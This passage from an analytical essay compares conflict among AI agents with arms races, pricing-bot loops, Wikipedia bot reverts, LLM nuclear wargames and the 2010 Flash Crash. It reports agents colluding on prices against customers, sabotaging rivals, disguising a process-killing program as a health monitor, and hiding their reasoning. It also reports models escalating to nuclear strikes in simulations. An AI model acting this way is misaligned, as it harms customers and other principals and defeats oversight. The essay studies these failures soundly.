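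Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems may not see this coming, because the pressure to commit before others do is also pressure to commit before thinking it through. He also argues that people rarely ruin themselves over threats because they find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a program can do so by altering its code. He says he isn't certain the problem is a big one, and his argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves, which today's agents generally don't do.

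A milder version can occur without agents modifying themselves. A principal who tells its agent to "never accept less than 60% of the server's time" has made a commitment before knowing who else will use the server. If a second principal gives its agent the same instruction, the two agents can't both comply.

Making agents more transparent can help them prevent each other's dangerous commitments, but it can also encourage such commitments. Clifton points out that a country that watches its rival closely can catch it building a doomsday device before the device is finished. But a driver in a game of chicken has a reason to throw out the steering wheel only if the other driver can see it. Clifton also suggests a softer commitment, in which an agent threatens to fight only if the other side refuses a particular split. This works if both sides have the same split in mind, but otherwise it leads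 back to Kokotajlo's war over definitions.

Training can also make agents more rigid. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants agents that avoid needless conflict without being exploitable, but warns that training them to resist exploitation may tie them more tightly to their current goals. That would make them harder for people to correct and presumably worse at making concessions.

### How well the theory fits the coding agents

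Two of Anthropic's experiments came out roughly as Fearon would expect. In one, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. They all paid the same wholesale price, could divide the profits in any way they liked, and met over many rounds, so none of Fearon's obstacles was large. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One remarked in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Both outcomes were worse for customers than a price war would have been. The agents did fight in the turf-war experiment, where they didn't know each other's instructions, could lock each other out, and wanted something they couldn't share.

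The details of the sabotage fit this explanation less well. A threat can win a concession only if the other side knows about it, but several agents hid what they were doing. One Opus 4.8 agent disguised the program that kept killing its rivals' processes as a system health monitor by giving it a harmless name. Anthropic also describes no case in which agents started fighting after rejecting each other's offers. The sabotage came first, and the offers came later or not at all.

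The truces also fit the theory poorly. They often began with messages that took no effort to write. In Fearon's model, such messages shouldn't change anything between sides with a reason to lie, but the other agents believed them. That suggests the missing information had never been closely guarded, and that nobody had asked for it.

The differences between models are the strongest evidence that many of these agents weren't bargaining at all. Every model faced the same obstacles, yet Mythos 5 made peace far more often than Opus 4.6. The Mythos models' skill at lockouts should have made striking first more tempting and agreements harder to keep, according to Fearon's theory. Fearon allows for such failures, noting that limited reasoning may matter more in real wars than secrets about military strength, but his theory covers cases where reasoning isn't the problem.

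The theory also can't predict how a single clash will end. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later article on the same puzzle, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Anthropic could rerun its dispute to check, which historians can't do with World War I. With some models, identical starting conditions led to a lockout in one run and four hours of stalemate in another.

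A variant of the experiment could show how much of the fighting was due to ignorance. Researchers would tell all three agents at the start what the others had been asked to do, and give them a place to talk. If the sabotage stopped, ignorance was probably the cause, and a shared notice board might prevent many such fights. If the agents still raced to lock each other out, they would need a way to enforce an agreement.

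## How automated reactions escalate

Whether a small clash between two sides grows into a large one depends on how strongly each reacts to what the other has just done. Fearon's obstacles can explain why the sides fail to make a deal, but not this escalation. It can happen even when neither side is hostile or aware that it has an opponent, as it did between two pricing programs on Amazon in 2011.

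### The $23 million textbook

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley went on Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes reloading the page until he worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The two prices the researcher first saw, which Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives in full, have the same ratio.

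Each daily round therefore multiplied each price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268. This number is the loop's feedback gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one full round of reactions. A disturbance keeps growing if the gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. A gain of 1.268 doubles the price about every three rounds. Ten rounds multiply it by 10.8, matching the rise from bordeebook's $2,198,177.95 to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

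Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to have the cheapest new copy by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book. Because it had a much longer record of good reviews, it could list a copy at a higher price, wait for a trusting customer, and then buy profnath's copy to fill the order. If the other seller had charged a fixed $10, profnath's program would have set its price at $9.98 and bordeebook's at $12.71, and neither price would have changed again. A programmer who tested either program against a fixed price would have found nothing wrong.

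The change in price each round depended on both sellers' rules together. Because profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, any markup above about 0.17% by the other seller would have made prices climb (1 ÷ 0.9983 is about 1.0017). If both sellers had used profnath's rule, prices would have fallen by about 0.34% a round.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath eventually noticed the climb. By 19 April its copy cost $106.23, and bordeebook's soon cost $134.97, again 1.2706 times as much. Lowering the price did not change the factor by which the two rules together multiplied prices each round. If profnath had left its own rule running too, prices would have climbed back to $23.7 million in about 51 daily rounds. Eisen points out that neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced. A maximum price in either one would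 have ended the climb early.

### Richardson's equations

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described the same kind of loop between the world wars, when he tried to put arms races into mathematics. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of arms that two countries hold. Richardson assumed that they change at these rates:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The term *ky* is the first country's reaction to its rival's arms, with *k* measuring the strength of that reaction. The term −*ax* represents how much the cost of its existing arms slows further arming. The constant *g* is a grievance that pushes the country to arm regardless of what its rival does, and a negative *g* represents goodwill. For the second country, *l*, *b* and *h* correspond to *k*, *a* and *g*. For two coding agents, *x* and *y* could be the effort each puts into guarding its work and disrupting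 the other's, and *a* and *b* would reflect how much that effort takes away from their real tasks.

Whether the race settles down depends on the feedback gain. Suppose both countries hold steady amounts, and the second then adds one unit and keeps it. The first arms until the extra drag equals the extra reaction, which takes *k*/*a* units. Likewise, the second adds *l*/*b* units for every unit the first adds. One full round therefore turns one unit into *kl*/(*ab*) units. This gain is below 1 exactly when *ab* is greater than *kl*, so the race settles if the product of the two drags exceeds the product of the two reactions.

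The two countries in the equations react continuously instead of taking turns, but the exact solution gives the same condition. Any departure from balance changes over time as a mix of two exponentials, whose growth rates *r* solve *r*² + (*a* + *b*)*r* + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0. Both rates are negative only if *ab* is greater than *kl*. The arms then settle at *x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*).

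The table shows two pairs of countries that start with no arms and have the same grievance, *g* = *h* = 3. In the stable pair, *k* = *l* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 2, so the gain is 1/4. In the runaway pair, *k* = *l* = 2 and *a* = *b* = 1, so the gain is 4.

| Year | Arms per country, stable pair | Arms per country, runaway pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 57.3 |

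All four countries are equally aggrieved, but the stable pair's arms level off at 3 while the runaway pair's keep growing. In this model, grievance doesn't determine whether arms level off, only how high they are if they do.

A high gain can also drive de-escalation. If the runaway pair has goodwill instead of grievance (*g* = *h* = −3), two countries that start with 4 units of arms each still race upwards, but if they start with 2, each cut prompts a further cut and both are disarmed in just over a year. Something like this may have happened in the turf-war experiment, where an agent that apologised and cleaned up often led the others to do the same.

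The equations' main omission is foresight. Each country reacts to the arms it sees now, without asking why its rival has them or what the rival will do next, and neither can decide to stop. Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The Amazon programs could only react in this way, so the model suits them well. It suits language-model agents less well, because they can review the record, recognise that they are in a loop and propose a truce. The model also omits moves that end a conflict at once, such as a lockout.

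### Wikipedia's bots

To measure the gain between real programs, a researcher first has to know which actions are reactions. This is hard to determine, and two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about Wikipedia bots, which are programs that make routine edits.

In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted reverts in ten years of edits from 13 language editions of Wikipedia. A revert undoes another editor's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot had reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human had reverted other humans 3 times. Among pairs of English bots with any reverts between them, 46% had reverted each other, compared with 9% of such human pairs. Bots typically reverted each other a month apart, so some of these exchanges lasted for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues described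 them as sterile "fights" between programs that nobody had designed to fight.

Tsvetkova and colleagues also noted that the higher count of reverts doesn't mean bots fight more than people, since bots make far more edits. On the English Wikipedia, 0.2% of bots' edits reverted another bot, while 7.9% of humans' edits reverted another human. Most of the supposed disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions, and they believed it had ended in 2013, when Wikidata, a central database, took over those links.

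In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) doubted that most of these reverts were fights. Both had edited Wikipedia for over ten years and worked for the foundation that runs it, so they knew what many of the bots were for. They gathered 561,936 cases up to the end of 2016 in which one bot had reverted another on an article in one of seven languages. In 94% of these cases, the reverted bot never responded on that article. Half of the reverts undid an edit that was at least 62 days old.

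Most of this was routine maintenance. In 2009, for example, someone changed the punctuation in the title of Wikipedia's article "Japan–United States relations". Pages that forwarded readers to the article then pointed to the wrong place, so a bot called Xqbot corrected them. Seven months later another person changed the title back, and DarknessBot corrected the forwarding pages again. This restored their earlier text exactly, so it counted as a revert of Xqbot. The two bots were running the same code and would have made the same corrections in each other's place. The people who renamed the article may have disagreed about the punctuation, or the style guide may have changed between the two renamings.

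Repairs of this kind and updates to links between languages made up about 96% of the reverts. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that genuine conflict between bots accounted for at most 4% of the total, and probably around 0.5%.

The two papers' figures are compatible because they count different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues checked whether two bots had ever reverted each other on any article, which is almost certain to happen between two housekeeping bots that work through thousands of articles. Geiger and Halfaker checked whether a bot that had been reverted then reverted the other bot on the same article, which is much closer to what people mean by a fight. Their reading of the data is more convincing, but their lower estimate isn't exact because they sorted most cases by the notes that bots attach to their edits, and those notes can be wrong. CyberBot II, for example, left notes about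 rescuing sources when a bug was making it delete those sources.

That bug caused one of the real conflicts in July 2016, when CyberBot II kept breaking references and AnomieBOT kept repairing them. They made 396 reverts across 15 pages, 41 of them on one article in four days. In a slower case, FrescoBot shortened the links on lists of mathematicians and Mathbot restored the longer form. This went on for two and a half years before anyone noticed.

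Even these fights did not escalate. Mathbot's last edit was no stronger than its first, so the gain was 1, and the exchange could have continued indefinitely without getting worse. In the turf-war experiment, by contrast, the agents' programs became increasingly aggressive. A company can't distinguish routine maintenance from an endless loop or an escalating fight just by counting how often its agents undo each other's work. It also has to know what each agent was trying to do, whether one was responding to the other, and whether the responses were getting stronger.

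Bots on Wikipedia need approval for each task before they may edit articles, their owners must answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves. So the low rate of conflict there doesn't show that unsupervised programs would rarely conflict, either.

### Language models in simulated crises

Bots like these can only respond in the ways their programmers wrote. Language models can choose a stronger response, and researchers have tested whether they do by having them play the leaders of rival countries. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most severely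 was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. Because the study included only one such model, some other difference could explain its behaviour. All five models are now several generations old.

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a larger study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options described in words, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000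 for all-out nuclear war.

The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels on this scale. Each model has 14 results because its game against itself counts twice, so one result is about 7%.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or displays (125+) | Tactical nuclear use (450+) | Threat of an all-out strike (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
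| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent stepped down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of all moves.

Unlike the nations in Richardson's equations, these players could think ahead, but this didn't reliably restrain them. In one game, Claude saw that both sides' defensive preparations could look like plans to attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described the situation as "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then ordered a large nuclear campaign, reasoning that backing down would encourage all its rivals.

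Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and kept predicting it until the end. GPT-5.2 would have looked much safer in a safety test without a deadline than in one with a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

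The rules of the game biased the results towards escalation. Payne included accidents, in which the software replaced a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that there were 46 accidents and none made an action milder. Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen extreme actions scoring 950 and 725, and the software changed both to 1,000. Payne says so in his main text, but he also cites GPT-5.2 as proof that a model could be "willing" to go that far, and some of his footnotes describe all-out war as its choice. The essay is right that this comparison with Claude is unfair, and the 14% in the table should not count as decisions by GPT-5.2.

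The essay also objects to the headlines. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reported that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use. The essay counts moves instead of games and finds that strikes on military targets or anything more severe made up at most 11% of any model's actions. Both figures can be true, since even a long game counts toward the 95% if it includes one strike. The more important criticism is that aggression tended to win. GPT-5.2 played with restraint in open-ended games against other models and lost all of them, so some of the escalation may have been good play under these rules.

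The role-play probably shaped the results too. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it kept describing its unpredictability as a tool. But the instructions described the leader of one of the two countries as unpredictable, and Claude made similar remarks when it played that leader. Some of what looks like a model's personality may therefore come from its assigned role. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a later study of prompts in Japanese, adds that Payne ran all his games in English.

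Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear escalation through wargames with human players, object more broadly that games played by language models provide data about the models and not about how people behave in a crisis (*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, 2026). They suspect the models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, and little has been written on how to accept defeat. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, for example by training a model on a different mix of texts.

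A model's behavior in such a game is also weak evidence of how it would behave in a real military system. The players had only a fictional scenario to go on and no superior to consult. A deployed system might have different instructions and limited permissions, and it might only advise an officer, who could ignore it. Not all of these differences make the real system safer, because an officer in a hurry might accept bad advice without checking it.

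The turf-war experiment is better evidence about ordinary software agents because its agents were doing realistic work. Mythos 5 nearly always made peace in that experiment, while Payne's models never conceded anything. The models and the tasks both differed, so either or both could explain the contrast. At most, Payne's games show that some capable models will keep escalating in a contest that rewards it, even when they can describe the danger.

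### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, worries about such reactions happening at machine speed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says armed forces have to go faster to keep up with each other. People can't intervene in trades that take milliseconds, and stock markets have crashed suddenly as a result. Scharre asks whether automated weapons could cause a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can control it. In Foreign Policy (2018), he wrote that regulators can halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no such fail-safe.

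Whether a disturbance grows depends on the gain, while the time per round determines how long people have to notice. At one round a day, the Amazon price would take seven weeks to go from $135 to $23.7 million. At one round a second, with the same rules, it would take less than a minute. Speed alone doesn't cause escalation, since fast reactions with a gain below 1 die out sooner than slow ones. But speed removes the chance for a person to correct a gain that is too high. Scharre is right that people often make that correction, and it was a person who reset the price of the book.

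His argument is strongest for conflicts carried out mostly by software, such as attacks on computer networks, electronic jamming or swarms of small drones. It is weaker for wars fought with ships and troops, which take hours or weeks to move however fast a computer gives the orders. But a fast clash can start a slower one. For example, if an automated network attack happened to disable part of a country's nuclear warning system, that country might think a first strike had begun.

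More time helps only if someone uses it to reconsider. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, recounts the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose screen showed five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. The models in Payne's games had time to think, writing about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns, but they still escalated. Automation can also give people more time, because a better warning system could detect an attack earlier or rule out a false alarm sooner.

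No war is known to have started in the way Scharre fears, so the likelihood of one is a matter of judgement, but his point about fail-safes doesn't depend on it. A stock exchange can stop every trader at once because they all trade on its system and have accepted its rules. Two armies have no such exchange, so each would have to halt its own machines and trust the other to do the same. This is the position of Fearon's two gunslingers.

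## The Flash Crash of 2010 and how far the comparison with AI agents goes

Stock markets have already had the kind of accident that Scharre fears for armies. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The fullest account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff of the two federal agencies that regulate futures and shares. Most of the trading that day came from programs with fairly simple rules, which makes the crash a useful test case for AI agents. It is also unusually well recorded, yet people still disagree about what caused it.

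### How the market worked

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract traded on a Chicago exchange. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The two sides of an E-mini settle in cash rather than shares, at $50 for each point of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 at the time. Investors who own shares and fear a fall can sell E-minis so that, if prices drop, the profit on the contracts offsets the loss on the shares.

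The exchange keeps an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the best offers to buy are for 500 contracts at 1,100 points and 500 at 1,099.75. Someone who sells 300 contracts gets 1,100 for all of them. Someone who sells 900 uses up the first offer and most of the second, so the price drops by a quarter of a point. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much.

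Buyers and sellers rarely turn up at the same moment, so market makers buy from one person and sell to another soon afterwards, earning a little on the difference in price. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade in a similar way but much faster and more often. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined every E-mini trade during market hours on 6 May and the three days before. It classed only 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, and those 16 made up about a third of the trading volume on the three earlier days.

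Neither group keeps what it buys for long. The 16 fast accounts together never held a net position of more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The E-mini market did not require either group to keep buying.

### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and offers to buy were already thinning out. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

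The rule was reasonable, because a seller who makes up only a small part of the trading should be less likely to push the price down. But the company had been more careful with an earlier sale of similar size. The CFTC and SEC report that for the earlier sale it combined manual trading with programs that also accounted for price and time, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

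At first there were enough buyers. They included high-frequency traders, investors who wanted to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who profit when two versions of the same thing have different prices. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling shares in the S&P 500 companies or in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index.

Then the fast traders began to sell what they had bought. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts while the fund's program and others were also selling, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes. With few other buyers left, the fast traders mostly traded with each other, passing contracts around in a way the official report compares to a hot potato. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

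By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy came to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day and about twice what usually waited at the best price. Duffy (2010), who ran the company that owns the exchange, told the US Senate that several traders sold a combined 1,100 contracts in the last half-second and the price dropped 12.75 points. Those trades were about one five-thousandth of that day's E-mini volume, and they moved a price that stood for the whole American stock market by 1.2%.

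At that point the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The software was designed to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next, and the software pauses trading if a chain would move the E-mini by more than six points. During the pause, traders could place, change or withdraw orders, but no trades went through. Trading restarted with an auction at 1,056.75 points, and within three minutes the price was 40 points higher.

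The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 while the price was rising.

### A program that sped itself up

The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes the feedback loop in the fund's program. Selling raised trading volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster. The loop's strength depended on who bought the contracts.

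Suppose the rest of the market trades 6,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does, which is close to the average for the previous three days. Let *m* be the number of contracts traded for each one the program sells. If a pension fund buys the contract and keeps it, *m* is 1. If a fast trader buys it, and four more sales follow before someone keeps it, *m* is 5. One extra sale this minute adds *m* to the volume and so 0.09*m* to the program's sales in the next minute. If this feedback gain of 0.09*m* is below 1, the program's sales settle at 540/(1 − 0.09*m*) a minute.

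| Contracts traded per contract sold (*m*) | Feedback gain | Sales per minute once the loop settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 593 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 982 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 5,400 |
| 12 | 1.08 | never settles |

A program that sells to patient buyers hardly speeds itself up, but one that sells to traders who quickly pass the contracts on can end up selling about nine times as fast, even though nobody new wants to sell. The value of *m* on 6 May is unknown because trading was heavy for other reasons as well.

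The designers had in effect used the number of trades as a stand-in for the number of willing buyers. On a normal day the two rise and fall together. In the last minutes before the pause, volume was enormous because the same contracts were changing hands repeatedly, but there were almost no willing buyers. The CFTC and SEC also conclude that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity when prices are moving sharply. A minimum price would have interrupted the selling, just as a maximum price would have ended the climb in the price of the $23 million textbook.

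### How the fall reached individual shares

The arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares by selling shares whenever they bought E-minis. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought during the fall, while the fast traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000. Most of the difference went to accounts that could take on larger positions, probably because they were also selling shares.

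In the share markets, many firms that usually stood ready to buy had programs that paused trading after a sharp price move. This gave staff time to check whether the prices were real and how much the firm could lose. Some firms then resumed trading but offered worse prices, and others stayed out. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but so many firms paused that sellers of some shares had almost nobody to sell to.

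Some shares therefore kept falling after 2:45, while the E-mini was recovering. Orders to sell at any price were matched with stub quotes, placeholder offers at absurd prices such as a penny. Market makers had posted these to meet a rule requiring them to always quote a price, and had never expected anyone to accept them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their level at 2:40. Many of the orders came from private investors.

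By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade that was 60% or more off the 2:40 price. Trades closer to that price stood, including sales at as much as 59% below it.

### Rival explanations

According to the official account, the market was nervous and had few buyers when a program that ignored the price made a very large sale. Fast traders bought from it but soon sold on what they had bought, and then the firms that normally bought shares generally pulled back. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, took this to mean that there was "no one culprit".

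CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected the day after the date on the report. It pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. In the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, the fund made less than 5% of all sales. It also sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising, which is hard to reconcile with the view that its selling alone brought the price down.

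CME Group had an interest in defending its own market, but its argument still needs an answer. Its comparison with total volume is weak because fast traders who buy and sell the same contract five times add a great deal to volume but nothing to the amount that somebody must finally hold. A better comparison is with the gap between long-term sellers and long-term buyers. That gap was about 34,000 contracts, and the fund had sold about 35,000 by then, so its program was large enough to account for all of it. This doesn't prove that the program caused the crash, because a few more buyers would also have closed the gap. Once buyers returned, the market absorbed another 40,000 contracts from the same program without trouble, which shows how much they mattered.

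CME Group (2015) later said that it and the regulators had concluded the futures market didn't cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the regulators' report, in which the sequence of events starts with a sale of futures.

A second dispute concerns the high-frequency traders. In early drafts of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms hadn't started the fall but seemed to have made it worse. They are more cautious in the published version. They compared the high-frequency traders' holdings with the price, second by second, and found that the relationship during the fall was much the same as on the three previous days. For the slower market makers, the relationship changed.

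Even on normal days, the fast traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, probably because they could react to new information before others withdrew their old offers. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of all sales that accepted a waiting offer to buy, but 55% of those in the last 100 contracts before a price drop. When there are many buyers, this costs slower traders a little money. When buyers are scarce, taking the last offers to buy at each price can speed up a fall, even though the program is doing what it did the day before. The published paper reports that the fast traders' sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with further large price drops, but it doesn't claim to show that they sped up the fall in this way.

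Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Kirilenko and colleagues summarise them as arguing that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. If so, people willing to buy SPY shares could no longer help absorb the selling of E-mini futures, although the two products were nearly the same. In the official account, arbitrageurs passed the selling on to the share markets, but the two accounts could both be right about different moments.

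Menkveld and Yueshen also disagree with Nanex, a company that sells market data, about what the fund's program did. Nanex says the program never sent orders that would trade at once, only orders that sat in the book until a buyer came. Menkveld and Yueshen find that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once. The difference matters because a seller who waits for buyers puts much less direct pressure on the price.

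In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. American authorities accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their own prices. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. But he had used the technique on many other days without a crash, and according to the authorities' complaint, he switched his program off at about 2:40 p.m. on the day of the crash, just before the steepest part of the fall. He may well have helped to weaken the market beforehand, but his guilty plea doesn't establish how much that contributed to the crash.

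These explanations include most of the same events but differ on which ones were necessary for the crash. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without the fund's program or without Sarao's trading, so the question may never have a firm answer.

### Why the diagnosis took months

SEC staff issued preliminary findings twelve days after the crash (SEC, 2010). The final report is dated 30 September, almost five months after an event that lasted about half an hour. Investigators had the power to demand records from everyone involved, and the exchanges had stored every trade.

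One cause of the delay was that the records came from many firms and exchanges and, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), were neither in a standard form nor fully automated. The volume of data was also large. Duffy told the Senate that the exchange's own review covered a period with more than three million system messages.

Trade records also leave things out. Kirilenko and colleagues had data on every E-mini trade, including the accounts on both sides, but not on orders that never led to a trade, such as those a spoofer cancelled.

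Later investigations were not necessarily faster. In October 2014, the yield on US Treasury bonds plunged and recovered within twelve minutes. Five American authorities studied the episode and reported nine months later that they had found no single cause.

### What AI agents have in common with the trading programs

The traders' speed left people too little time to understand what was happening. AI agents are much slower than high-frequency traders. A language model may need seconds or minutes to write out a plan, so a collapse within half a second is unlikely. But thirteen minutes passed between the start of the fund's program and the pause, and a group of agents can do a lot in that time. Most companies would struggle to notice a problem that quickly.

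AI agents can form the same kind of loop, in which an agent measures something that its own actions are changing. Suppose several manufacturers use agents to buy memory chips, and each agent treats a jump in other firms' orders as a sign of a coming shortage. One large order leads the others to order early, which looks like further evidence of a shortage. Unlike the fund's program, an agent that can reason might ask why orders are rising. But it sees the other firms' orders but not the reasons for them, so it may not be able to tell a real shortage from nervous buying.

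The crash most resembles conflict between AI agents in that rules that are sensible for each participant alone can do damage in combination. Neither the fast traders nor the firms that paused needed a new or reckless strategy to do damage on 6 May. SEC staff (2020) later reviewed the evidence and concluded that algorithmic trading has mostly improved markets in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse. Likewise, testing several AI agents together in a quiet month may not show how they behave under stress.

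Withdrawal is the least obvious similarity, because an agent that stops to ask a person seems to be behaving well, as the trading programs seemed to be when they paused. But suppose a hundred shops rely on agents to accept deliveries, and a faulty weather alert makes every agent stop and wait for instructions. Each shop is being careful, but together they leave the lorries with nowhere to unload. Agents should still be able to stop, but somebody has to know how many will stop at once and who will do their work in the meantime.

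### Where the comparison fails

An order to an exchange has only a few parts, such as the product, the quantity and the price. A computer can check each part and add up the orders of thousands of traders, which is how the exchange could tell within a fraction of a second that something was wrong. Agents mostly communicate in ordinary language. No one can add up messages like "I've cleaned up the old files, go ahead", so a dangerous build-up is much harder to measure.

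Agents can also explain their actions to each other, which the traders couldn't easily do. E-mini trading is anonymous, so buyers on 6 May couldn't tell whether the selling came from one fund protecting its shares or from people who knew of some disaster. The fund had no easy way to explain itself through the order book, and if it had, other traders might have exploited the explanation. In the turf-war experiment, the coding agents often settled their conflict after leaving each other a note. Being able to explain is an advantage in small disputes between agents whose principals have nothing to hide.

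Records of interactions between AI agents are worse than those of the Flash Crash. The E-mini's trades all took place on one exchange, which recorded each trade's time and order. When agents from four companies interact, each company keeps its own logs and may record different things, and no regulator can yet demand all four sets in a common format. Agents do leave written reasoning, which might have saved the investigators of 2010 some guesswork, but some of the agents in Anthropic's mathematics incident decided to disguise theirs. Diagnosing a failure across several companies' agents could easily take longer than the five months needed in 2010, when investigators had good records and legal powers.

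The exchange could also halt all trading in the E-mini with a single command. CME Group says that the pause gave buyers time to return. One crash can't prove that, since the price might have been low enough to attract them anyway, but the timing is consistent with it. No single command could halt trading in shares, because they traded on several exchanges with different rules, and shares hit their worst prices of the day after the E-mini had started to recover. AI agents that belong to different owners are even more scattered than the share markets and, like Scharre's armies, usually have no exchange between them that could halt them all.

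Because agents are scattered across companies, their failures are also less likely to spread. A price fall in Chicago reached New York in moments because arbitrageurs profited by trading on the difference between the two markets. If two coding agents wreck one company's server, nothing automatically spreads the damage to other companies. For now, this may be the strongest reason to expect most failures among agents to stay small, although it becomes weaker as more agents depend on the same models and services.

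A market crash also attracts the buyers who end it, because a share worth $40 is a bargain at $20. On 6 May, those buyers arrived within minutes. Further damage to a codebase doesn't make it more attractive to repair, so the damage from several agents can continue unless a person steps in or the agents decide to stop.

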